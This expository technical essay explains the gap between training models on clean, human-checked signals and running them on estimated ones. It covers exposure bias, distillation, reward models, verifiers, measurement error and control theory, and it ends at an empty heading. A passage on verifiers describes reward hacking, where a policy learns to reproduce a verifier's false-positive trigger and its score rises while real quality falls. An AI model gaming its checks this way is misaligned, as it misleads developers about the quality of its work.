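# Training on Clean Oversight Signals and Running on Estimated Ones

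## What the gap is and where it arises

Many machine-learning systems are chains of models, where one model's output is an input to the next. Developers often train the later model on inputs that people have checked, then run it on the earlier model's estimates. In a chatbot's content filter, for example, one model, a classifier, labels each incoming request harmful or harmless. A second model takes the request and its label and decides whether to answer, refuse, or pass the request to a human reviewer. The developers train this second model on requests that people have labelled carefully, so a request marked harmful in training is always harmful. Once the filter is in service, nobody has time to label each request, so the second model gets the classifier's label instead, which may be wrong.

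Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The second model therefore receives 585 flags, of which about 15% are correct, compared with 100% in training. If the model has learned to refuse every flagged request, it now refuses 495 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones. Neither model is faulty by the standards of its own training, but the second never had to weigh the flag against the text of the request, because in training the flag alone always gave the right answer.

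The human-checked label is a clean signal, meaning one that is correct, or treated as correct, during training. The classifier's guess is an estimated signal. The classifier is the upstream component, and the model that acts on its label is the downstream component.

### Where the change occurs

The change from clean to estimated signals occurs in three places: the earlier text or actions a model continues from, intermediate labels such as the filter's flag, and the rewards or verdicts that guide training.

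Language models meet it whenever they write. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text y in answer to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Developers usually train a language model on next-token prediction, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next in an existing text. The model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in that text, even where it would have written something else. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) traces this method, called teacher forcing, to Williams and Zipser in 1989. When the model answers a user, it has no existing text of the answer to follow, so it picks a token, appends it to the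 history and predicts the next token from the result. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) calls this mode free running. The same model is then both the upstream component, which produces a token, and the downstream component, which uses that token at the next step.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this discrepancy exposure bias, because training exposes the model to real text and never to its own predictions. A wrong token becomes part of the history for every later prediction. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that an early mistake can put the model in a situation that did not occur in training, and that the mistake can then grow quickly.

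Every model trained by teacher forcing has this discrepancy, but it does not necessarily cause harm. A model may predict sensibly from a history it has never seen, just as it does from a new prompt. It is therefore better to keep the term exposure bias for the harm that arises because the model was not trained on its own mistakes. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) similarly treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise by some standard, usually unstated, other than likelihood.

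The same gap arises outside text. Recordings of a careful human driver show the road from the middle of the lane, but a driving model trained on them will eventually leave the middle once it steers for itself. Researchers in control and reinforcement learning noticed the problem before it came up for text, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

The gap also arises in distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In the common version, the teacher writes answers in advance and the student learns them by next-token prediction. These answers may contain errors, but they count as clean signals because training treats them as correct. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, stress that the student still never predicts from its own earlier output during training.

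Such a stock of answers is off-policy data. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the model whose outputs or actions developers are training or scoring. On-policy data come from that model, and off-policy data come from people, other models or scripted prompts. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "on-policy" in reinforcement learning proper refers only to output from the current version of the model, while in work on preference training it can also refer to output from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

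Intermediate labels are findings about an input that a later component uses alongside the raw input or in place of it. Developers like them because people can inspect the intermediate step. For example, the models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) predict bone spurs and other findings from a knee x-ray, then grade the arthritis from those findings. A later component trained on human annotations receives predicted labels in use, and some of them will be wrong. The predicted labels may also take a different form. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025), a human annotation is a plain yes or no, while the predictor outputs a confidence such as 0.7. A component trained only on the human annotations has had no training on values like that.

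In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that can follow instructions. Developers collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores the quality of any answer. The policy then writes new answers, and the training algorithm uses the reward model's scores to update it. The human judgements are the clean signal, and the reward model's scores stand in for them. The reward model is therefore already in use while the policy is still being trained.

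Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, usually for a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers by what they do. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests or put a proof through a proof checker. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. A simple answer checker has had no training, but its verdict is still an estimate. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

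Gupta and Joshi write r\* for the reward that the designer intends and r̃ for the reward that the verifier gives. The false positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r\* = 0), the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r\* = 1), the share of right outputs that it rejects. The designer must also choose what r\* rewards. If the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a right answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive when the verifier accepts it.

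### Why developers train on clean signals anyway

For language models, the practice is less of a shortcut than it may seem, because the product formula above is exact and each factor in it is conditioned on the true earlier tokens. *Generalization in Generation* points out that using these true histories follows from fitting the model by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the parameters that make the training text most probable.

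Teacher forcing also speeds up training. Because the whole text is there from the start, a modern network can compute its predictions for all positions in a single pass, as Duckworth and colleagues explain. If the histories had to come from the model's own output, the fiftieth token would have to wait for the forty-ninth. Teacher forcing makes training more stable too. A model's own tokens are close to random early in training, and Bengio and colleagues warn that learning from them then could be very slow. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes much the same tradeoff, in which teacher forcing makes training efficient and stable but creates a mismatch when the model is used.

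Clean labels also let developers reuse the parts of a pipeline. A decision model trained on true labels is not tied to any particular classifier, so developers can improve or replace the classifier without changing the rest. A decision model trained on a particular classifier's predictions adapts to them, which Koh and colleagues describe as a benefit of training the two parts in sequence, but some of what it learned may no longer hold when the classifier changes.

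Developers can train both components together for the best final result, but the intermediate values may then drift from their intended meanings. The value for "bone spur", for example, may come to include whatever helps predict the grade, so a doctor who reads or corrects it no longer knows quite what it refers to. According to Zhang and colleagues, training the downstream component on true labels keeps the values closest to their human meaning but also creates the mismatch.

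For rewards, the obstacle is mostly cost. Training produces far more outputs than people could judge, so developers pay for a limited number of careful judgements or write a cheap automated check, and rely on these to score the rest.

### Three causes of loss

Random error in the signal is the simplest cause of the gap, and the only one in the content filter figures, where the classifier is wrong at fixed rates. Gupta and Joshi, following an earlier controlled study, call a verifier's error random when it depends on nothing about the question or the response except whether the answer is right. An error is systematic when it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. For example, a classifier that flags a random 5% of harmless requests makes random errors, while one that flags every question containing the word "poison" makes systematic errors.

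The cases the signal is applied to can also drift. Suppose the developers had tested the classifier on a set of requests, half of them harmful. With the same rates of 90% and 5%, about 95% of its flags would have been right, and the fall to 15% in service would come entirely from the different mix of requests. Often the error rates change as well, for instance when users write in a language missing from the classifier's training data. Exposure bias is largely drift, since training did not cover the model's own histories. A similar problem arises when a reward model trained on an early policy's answers is used to score a later policy's. Gupta and Joshi observe that a verifier's errors also shift as the policy improves.

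Drift of this kind can happen even when nothing is exploiting the signal's weak points, but optimisation does exploit them. A person who rewords a harmful request until the classifier lets it through is optimising against the classifier, and a training algorithm can do the same thing mechanically. Say a policy writes eight wrong answers to a mathematics problem, and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The algorithm makes that answer more likely, exactly as it would a correct one. If the mistake came from something the policy can reproduce, such as a stock phrase, the phrase will appear more often in the next round and earn more reward. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors can't be exploited this way, because repeating the answer does not repeat the mistake. Lambert calls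 the general pattern, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls, over-optimisation. When the policy is plainly collecting reward without doing the task, the usual term is reward hacking.

The causes can occur together. A policy's output also drifts during optimisation, and much of the new output does not exploit any error. The causes are still worth distinguishing because tests measure some better than others. A fresh sample of the same kind of requests gives a fair estimate of a classifier's random error. But it cannot show the effect of drift, because it contains none, and it can badly understate an exploitable error that is rare until training makes it common.

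### How this differs from label noise

This gap differs from the usual label-noise problem in machine learning, in which the training data are wrong and the inputs at test time are sound. For example, an annotator marks some photographs of wolves as dogs, and the classifier that learns from them later receives good photographs. The content filter is instead trained on correct labels and then given wrong ones in use.

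The usual ways of handling label noise therefore do not work here. When annotators' mistakes are random, more data tend to average them out, and a test on carefully labelled examples shows how much damage remains. For the content filter, a hundred times as many human-checked labels would only confirm the rule that flagged requests are harmful. The second model would score perfectly on a test that supplied human-checked labels.

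With rewards, the gap is harder to distinguish from ordinary label noise, because a verifier's mistaken verdict is a wrong training label for the policy. Some verifier errors also begin as wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi list wrong or incomplete reference answers among the points where errors enter, along with faults in extracting the answer, faults in the checker itself, and access that lets the policy alter the verifier. Unlike the errors in a fixed set of noisy labels, a verifier's errors can become more frequent during training, because the policy's own outputs determine which verdicts come next. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and the policy learns to give answers of that kind, the verifier can end up accepting most of the wrong answers it receives, with no change to its code.

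## Theory of a single hand-off from a true signal to an estimate

Statisticians and control engineers studied the change from true inputs to estimated ones long before language models existed, and for simple systems they can calculate how much it worsens performance. Part of the loss is unavoidable because an estimate carries less information than the true value. The rest arises because a rule fitted to true inputs gives the estimate too much weight, and a better rule would avoid this loss.

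### A linear example

Let x be the true signal, for example the severity of wear in a knee joint, counted from the average patient. Let y be the outcome that the downstream component predicts, and let w be the upstream component's reading of x:

y = x + e

w = x + u

The noise terms e and u are independent of x and of each other, and all three follow normal distributions with mean zero. The variance is 1 for x, 0.25 for e and 0.5 for u.

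A downstream model trained on many pairs of x and y learns to predict that y equals x. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, is 0.25, because it cannot predict e. In use, the model receives w instead of x and predicts that y equals w. The gap is then e − u, so the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

A model trained on pairs of w and y learns a different slope, 2/3, because least squares divides the covariance of w and y, which is 1, by the variance of w, which is 1.5. The refitted model therefore shrinks every reading by a third towards the average, because noise usually accounts for part of an extreme reading. A rule that predicts bw has an error of 0.25 + (1 − b)² + 0.5b², which is smallest, at 0.583, when b = 2/3.

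The error rises by 0.5 when w replaces x. Of that, 0.333 comes from lost information that no downstream training can recover, and the other 0.167 comes from having trained on clean signals. If the reading has noise variance v, the unavoidable part is v/(1 + v) and the avoidable part is v²/(1 + v), so the avoidable part is v times as large. When v is 0.1, the avoidable part is 0.009, and retraining would hardly be worthwhile. When v is 1, the clean-trained rule does no better than always predicting the average.

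### Passing on a best estimate

The upstream component can do the shrinking instead, by reporting E[x | w] rather than the raw reading w. E[x | w] is the average true value among all cases with that reading, which here is 2w/3. The clean-trained rule then predicts 2w/3 and gets an error of 0.583, with no retraining. This works for any linear rule, because the average of a + bx over the possible values of x is a plus b times the average of x.

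Such an estimate is calibrated, meaning that among the cases where it is 0.6, the true values average 0.6. A raw reading is not calibrated even though its errors average zero, because the cases with a reading of 1.5 have true values that average 1. The content filter's classifier had a cruder version of the same fault, since it output "harmful" where a calibrated estimate would have been 0.15.

The rescue fails once the rule is curved. Suppose that y = x² + e, with the same variances as before, and that the downstream model has learned to square its input. For a given reading, x is spread around the best estimate with a leftover variance of 1/3. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

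E[x² | w] = (E[x | w])² + 1/3

A model that squares the best estimate therefore predicts too low by 1/3, whatever the reading. If it squares the raw reading instead, it predicts too high by 0.5 on average, and its mean squared error is much higher.

| Input to the clean-trained rule | Error when y = x + e | Error when y = x² + e |
|---|---|---|
| True signal x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Raw reading w | 0.75 | 3.00 |
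| Best estimate E[x \| w] | 0.583 | 1.472 |
| For comparison: the best rule based on w | 0.583 | 1.361 |

Statisticians face this problem when they fill in missing data. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) examines a predictor that is optimal on complete data but receives the expected value of each missing entry. The result is a good approximation unless the predictor is strongly curved in some direction in which the missing values also remain very uncertain. However, for most nonlinear predictors the combination is not optimal, even though the predictor and the filled-in values are each optimal on their own. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives an example with two identical inputs, where y depends on the first input plus the square of the second. If the second is missing, the first determines it exactly, so the filled-in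 value gives the right prediction. With a little noise between the two inputs, some variance remains and the prediction is no longer right.

A threshold is an extreme kind of curve. Suppose a surgeon operates when x exceeds 1, as it does in 15.9% of patients. Applying the same rule to the raw reading selects 20.7% of patients, and applying it to the best estimate selects 11.0%. A patient with a best estimate of 0.9 falls below the threshold but has a 43% chance of a true value above it. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, not operating on this patient is still the right decision. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a needless operation, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance that x exceeds 1 is greater than one in eleven, which means at any best estimate above about 0.23. A model could not have learned that cut-off from the clean training data, because x was never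 uncertain in those data.

### The right target

In each of these settings, the downstream component should predict E[y | estimate], the average outcome among cases with that estimate. If it must choose an action, it should choose the one with the lowest average loss among those cases. If it has other inputs, it should condition the average on them too.

An input that adds nothing once x is known can still help when the downstream model has only an estimate of x. Suppose the model also receives a second reading of x, with independent noise of variance 0.5. A model trained on the true x gives this reading no weight. In use, the two readings together would allow an error of 0.45, but the clean-trained model's error stays at 0.75, or at 0.583 if the upstream component passes on the best estimate from the first reading alone. In the content filter, the text of the request is such an input. Khudyakov,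 Gorfine and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of covariate measurement error on risk prediction*, found that when a medical risk model had to use an error-prone measurement, adding a variable correlated with that measurement substantially improved its predictions. The added variable carried no information about the outcome beyond what the true measurements would have given.

The direct way to learn E[y | estimate] is to train on estimates. *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models* (Kukush and Senko, 2020) proves that this works for linear and polynomial rules when the true input and the noise are normally distributed. Ordinary least squares on noisy inputs gets the true coefficients wrong, as with the slope of 2/3 above, but with enough data its predictions approach the best possible ones. Someone who only wants to predict therefore gains nothing from recovering the true coefficients,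 as long as the noise in use is the same as in the training data.

That proviso matters because, if the upstream component improves until its readings are exact, the rule with slope 2/3 has an error of 0.361, while the original clean-trained rule has 0.25. Kukush and Senko warn that a model fitted to experimental data and applied to real subjects usually faces a different noise level. The true coefficients then become useful again, because a developer who knows them and the new noise level can work out the new best rule.

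The refitted rule must also be able to take the shape of the best prediction. If y depends on the absolute value of x, its graph is a sharp V, but the best prediction from a noisy reading w is a V with a rounded bottom. Kukush and Senko show that a refit restricted to sharp Vs is not guaranteed to reach that prediction. A similar problem can arise when y depends on x². If x does not average zero, the best prediction contains a term in w as well as one in w², and a refit without the w term can have very large errors.

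### Prediction models in medicine

Medical researchers often develop a risk model on careful measurements and then hand it to clinics that measure more roughly. A study may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, for example, while a busy doctor takes one. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated what happens to such models. They generated patients whose risk of an outcome followed a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They then gave the people developing the model and the people using it different versions of each measurement:

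measurement = ψ + θ × true value + random noise

Here ψ is a constant shift and θ stretches or compresses the scale. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 in each setting, and the true value had a standard deviation of 1. Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 scenarios with one or two predictors. In each scenario, they fitted a model on 2,000 simulated patients, tested it on another 2,000, and repeated this 10,000 times.

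The study tracked discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 means they are, and a slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

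With one predictor and purely random noise, models that moved to noisier measurements fell in discrimination from 0.745 to 0.655 on average, and their median calibration slope was 0.38. Models that moved to cleaner measurements rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but their slope was about 3.1, which means that their predictions varied far too little. When the noise level stayed the same, the slope was 1, however noisy the measurements were. Khudyakov and colleagues also found that a model fitted on error-prone measurements stays well calibrated, although it can lose much of its discrimination.

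All the lost discrimination came from lost information, because a wrong slope cannot change how a single predictor ranks patients. Consistent with this, models developed on the noisier measurements had a discrimination of 0.655 on their own data, the same as the transported models. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, reflects both the lost information and the wrong rule. It was 0.204 for models developed and used on the cleaner measurements, 0.230 for models developed and used on the noisier ones, and 0.257 for models that moved from clean to noisy. About half of the increase from 0.204 to 0.257 therefore came from the mismatch, which a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed.

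Adding a constant 0.25 to every measurement made the models overestimate risk across the board but did not change how they ranked patients. Making the measurements noisier only for patients who had the outcome did more harm, reducing discrimination from 0.706 to 0.655 and the slope to 0.55. In models with two predictors, performance suffered less when one was measured the same way in both settings. Luijken and colleagues conclude that the cleanest possible data do not necessarily make the best model, and that developers should collect measurements the way the clinic will.

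The damage is sometimes too small to matter. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, first simulated models that predict the time until an event. In the worst scenarios, these did worse than a model that gave every patient the same average risk. They then tested how a real model of six-year diabetes risk would perform if patients reported their own height and weight instead of having them measured. They added errors to the body mass index records of about 15,000 people, using a plausible range for self-reporting errors from earlier studies, and reran the model. Discrimination and overall accuracy barely changed. In extreme cases the model overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.5, but the average predicted risk was only around 1%, so they thought clinical decisions were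 unlikely to change. A developer with a realistic idea of the upstream errors can run the same kind of test on any pipeline before release.

### Control with an estimated state

In control engineering, the downstream component is a controller and the signal is the state of a machine, such as its position and speed. The sensors usually give only a partial and noisy reading of that state. The best-understood version of the problem is the linear-quadratic one, in which the next state s′ depends linearly on the current state s and the action a, and the cost is quadratic:

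s′ = As + Ba + disturbance

reading = Cs + sensor noise

cost per step = sᵀQs + aᵀRa

The matrices A, B and C describe the machine, and Q and R set how heavily the designer penalises deviations and effort. If the controller receives the true state, the best action is a fixed linear function of it, a = −Ks. This controller is the linear quadratic regulator.

When only readings are available and the noise is normally distributed, a Kalman filter estimates the state. It predicts the next state from the last estimate and the last action, then corrects that prediction by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The result is the average state given all readings so far, the counterpart of E[x | w]. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the best controller then applies the same K to this estimate as if it were a noiseless measurement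 of the state. Treating an estimate as the truth in this way is called certainty equivalence.

This is consistent with the x² example, even though the loss here is also a square. Suppose an action a moves the signal from x to x + a, with a loss of (x + a)². Given a reading w, the expected loss is (E[x | w] + a)² + 1/3. A controller that treats the estimate as the truth chooses a = −E[x | w] and predicts a loss of zero, when the average loss is actually 1/3. Its prediction is wrong, but its action is the best available because no action can reduce the 1/3. The same argument holds over many steps as long as the actions do not affect how uncertain the estimate is, which is the case in a linear system with a known model.

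The regulator that receives the true state also has guaranteed stability margins, so the system stays stable as long as the machine differs from the designer's model by no more than a known amount. In 1978 John Doyle proved by counterexample that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

Doyle's example has a state of two numbers, s₁ and s₂, that grow if left alone. The action pushes s₂, a disturbance hits both, and a noisy sensor reads only s₁. The best controller pushes against the sum of the two estimates with a strength f, which grows with the penalty on the state. The filter corrects both estimates with a strength d, which grows with the size of the disturbance. Now let the real push be m times the commanded one, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

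1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

When d and f are both 10, the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. When both are 100, an actuator just over 0.01% too strong makes it unstable. If the controller received the true state, the only condition would be m > 2/f, so with f at 10 the system would be stable for any push above a fifth of the actuator's rated push.

The product df explains the difference. An error in m makes the filter predict the wrong effect for every push, and the strength of the push, f, multiplies that error. The filter then treats the resulting error as a disturbance and corrects for it with strength d, which changes the next push. The fast responses that make the controller and the filter each optimal for the assumed machine also amplify any departure from it. The guarantee for the true-state regulator does not cover this problem because that system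 has no internal prediction.

The fragility also arises when the two parts are designed together. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took a version of Doyle's example that acts ten times a second, in which the optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07% too strong. They searched for a policy by trial and improvement on the reward alone, without a filter or a model of the machine. The best policy they found had a reward 8.3% worse than the optimum and became unstable when the actuator was about 1.1% too strong. The weakness therefore lies in the objective, which rewards average performance on one exact machine. Adding more random disturbance in training does not help, and in this example it makes the stability margins smaller. Randomly varying the actuator's strength during training did widen them, but it worsened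 the average reward.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that fragility also makes a system harder to learn from data. They derived a lower limit on how far any controller learned from a given number of recorded runs falls short of the optimum. The limit depends on how sensitive the controller's performance is to errors in the estimated model, and on how much information the recordings contain about the quantities that matter. In their variant of Doyle's example, reducing the sensor noise and the penalty on effort a hundredfold multiplies the shortfall by about a thousand. Certainty equivalence, which here means estimating the machine's model and then designing as if it were exact, still matches the best achievable rate once data are plentiful, but it can still need an enormous amount of data before it is safe to rely on.

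When a pipeline has a learned upstream component, good average performance with the current estimates does not show how the system will behave if the upstream errors change slightly. Developers have to test that separately.

### Limits for neural networks

The linear rule in the first example gives a definite answer for any number it receives, but training a neural network only on labels of 0 and 1 does not determine its output at 0.7. Many different networks fit the training data equally well and disagree there. The theory therefore defines the right output, E[y | estimate], but does not predict how far a given network will be from it. Researchers have to measure this error by giving trained networks predicted labels, or by retraining them on such labels.

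The sizes of the losses do not carry over either. The 0.167 above follows from known variances and normal distributions. A developer applying the curvature condition for missing data would need to know how the true outcome depends on the true signal and how widely the true signal varies around each estimate, and nobody knows these things for a reward model's score of an essay.

Control theorists have extended some guarantees to learned perception, such as a network that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) analyzes a controller that was designed for perfect perception but receives learned estimates. It bounds the resulting loss in performance in terms of the perception error and the system's sensitivity to measurement noise. This bound requires a limit on the error everywhere in the region where the system operates, which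 is a much stronger condition than a low average error on a test set. The guarantee in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) covers only a region around the training data, and only if the controller is robust enough to keep the system inside it.

Certainty equivalence also requires that actions not affect the estimate's accuracy. A policy trained against a reward model violates this condition because its outputs determine which of the reward model's errors occur. Doyle's counterexample rules out a general guarantee of robustness but doesn't show how common fragility is, so we can't infer from it whether a typical pipeline of neural networks would fail after a 0.01% change in one component or survive a 10% change.

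## Theory of errors that accumulate over many steps

In the linear example and the medical risk models, an estimate reaches the downstream component once. In a language model or a driving policy, this happens at every step, hundreds or thousands of times in a run. Most of the theory of this repeated process comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies the actions of an expert, such as a human driver or a stronger model. Teacher forcing is imitation learning from recorded text.

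### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from imitating recordings of an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. The task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the share of the expert's states in which the learner picks a different action from the expert.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so the error rates measured on the recordings still apply.
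2. Over T steps these rates add up to Tε, so the chance of making any mistake is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that its training did not cover. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which comes to at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%, and the expected extra cost is at most 10. The expected extra cost reaches 10 only if every mistake falls on the first step. If the learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is 4.9. Doubling T to 200 raises that number to 18.8, nearly four times as many, so the growth is still close to quadratic.

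Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a sequence predictor trained on correct previous outputs makes this many mistakes on average:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

The task of repeating a single bit fits the formula. A wrong copy makes all later copies wrong until a second mistake flips the bit back. With the numbers above, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes.

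The bound is a worst case, and a learner that behaves sensibly in unfamiliar states will do much better. The bound is also uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T, because the total cost can't exceed T. For a 2,000-token text, it is informative only if the model departs from the expert on fewer than one token in 2,000.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proved a bound for a learner whose error rate is ε on the states it reaches by itself. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the learner's expected extra cost over T steps is at most uTε.

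The proof compares a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the learner hands over one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t, so the extra cost is at most u, and it arises only if the learner and the expert disagree there. Summing the T comparisons between a run by the expert alone and a run by the learner alone gives the bound uTε.

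If a wrong action affects only the step on which it occurs, u is 1, and the bound with the earlier numbers is 0.1 instead of 10. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course, the bound is 0.5. If nobody can recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. Training on the learner's own states therefore helps with mistakes that can be corrected, such as a car drifting towards the kerb, but not with irreversible ones, such as driving off a bridge.

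The comparison of 10 with 0.1 is slightly unfair, because ε measures something different in each case. A learner that errs on 0.1% of the states an expert visits may err far more often on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Its guarantee depends on how well the best available policy does across all the states collected. If no available policy handles both the expert's states and the learner's, ε stays high however long training lasts.

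Song and Zheng apply both bounds to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. They caution that the linear bound needs an expert that gives good advice in any state. A teacher model's predictions may be poorly calibrated after a badly garbled history from the student, and a student that matches them may not learn to recover. Text also differs from driving in that each token stays in the history, so the model can't return to an earlier state. It recovers only if later tokens correct the mistake or don't depend on it.

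### The argument that long texts must fail

A simpler argument is more pessimistic. If each token of a text is independently wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens contains no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular version of this argument to a 2023 post by the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun. The post's title called models that generate text one token at a time "exponentially diverging and doomed".

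The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one average rate applies to every token whatever came before it. When errors cluster, more texts contain no errors. If errors came in runs of ten and a run started at one token in a thousand, about 1% of tokens would still be wrong, but 90% of 100-token texts would be error-free.

The probability that a sequence contains no errors is exactly the product of the terms 1 − eₜ, where eₜ is the chance that token t is wrong after a history with no errors. This holds even if errors are not independent. The product includes only correct histories, so exposure bias does not affect it. Two models could have the same product even if one continued much better than the other after making a mistake.

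The argument also relies on the assumption that errors are irreversible, since a text counts as a failure from the first wrong token onwards. This is reasonable for a password but wrong for an essay in which the writer gives a wrong date and corrects it in the next sentence.

### A model with recovery

A model with two states, correct and wrong, shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong run recovers with probability r. In the long run, as many runs go wrong as recover, so if w is the share that are wrong, (1 − w)e = wr. This gives w = e/(e + r). With e = 0.01, the results are:

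| Chance of recovery per step | Wrong after 100 steps | Wrong after 1,000 steps | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With no recovery, 37% of runs are still correct after 100 steps, as in the popular argument. The share of runs that have never gone wrong is also 37% in the other two rows, because recovery does not prevent the first slip. Recovery shortens each slip, to an average of 50 steps when r is 2% and 5 steps when r is 20%. This average length corresponds to u in the linear bound. With r at 20%, uTε is 5 × 100 × 0.01, or 5 wrong steps out of 100.

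In this model, exposure bias lowers r. For example, a language model that could have learned to recover in 20% of steps might recover in only 2%. A test that supplies correct histories measures e but not r, so two language models could score the same on next-token prediction even if one spends 5% of its steps in error and the other 33%. To measure r, a developer has to let the language model run freely, or put mistakes into its history and see what it does next.

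Even a small share of irreversible errors is enough to bring back the exponential decline in the chance of success. If 1% of steps contain an error and one error in twenty is irreversible, the chance of avoiding all irreversible errors is about 95% over 100 steps, 61% over 1,000 and less than 1% over 10,000. For long outputs, the rate of irreversible errors therefore matters more than the overall error rate.

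### Tokens that carry long-range risk

Arbuzov and colleagues develop a similar idea by dividing tokens into two groups. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical operator, depend on distant context and can send the rest of the text in the wrong direction. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the others. With k key tokens among n, they estimate the chance of a correct text as

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

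where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They assume that e_non falls towards zero as context accumulates, and that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls only as a power of the length. If k stops growing, so does the risk, because the text has already made all its important decisions.

Their main evidence for the division is Fang and colleagues' finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A model's performance on other tasks correlates closely with how well it predicts those tokens, but hardly at all with how well it predicts the remaining 91%. This supports the claim that tokens differ in importance, but not the claim that k grows slowly, because a fixed share of 9% means that k grows in proportion to n. With e_key at 0.01 and no other errors, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct 40%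 of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens only 0.01% of the time. If k were instead the square root of n, the longer text would be correct 37% of the time.

The model is also sensitive to errors assumed to be minor. If e_non stayed at 0.001 instead of falling to zero, the 9,100 ordinary tokens in the longer text would by themselves reduce the chance of a correct text to about 0.01%. The model avoids this result only if most slips in ordinary tokens are harmless, in which case they should not count as errors.

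Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, which they regard as incompatible with independent token errors. But independent errors can produce the same gain, because the right answer wins the vote if 37% of answers are right and the rest are spread over many different wrong values. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The idea of unequal tokens is plausible, but the predicted rates of decline are still guesses.

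### When plain imitation avoids the growth

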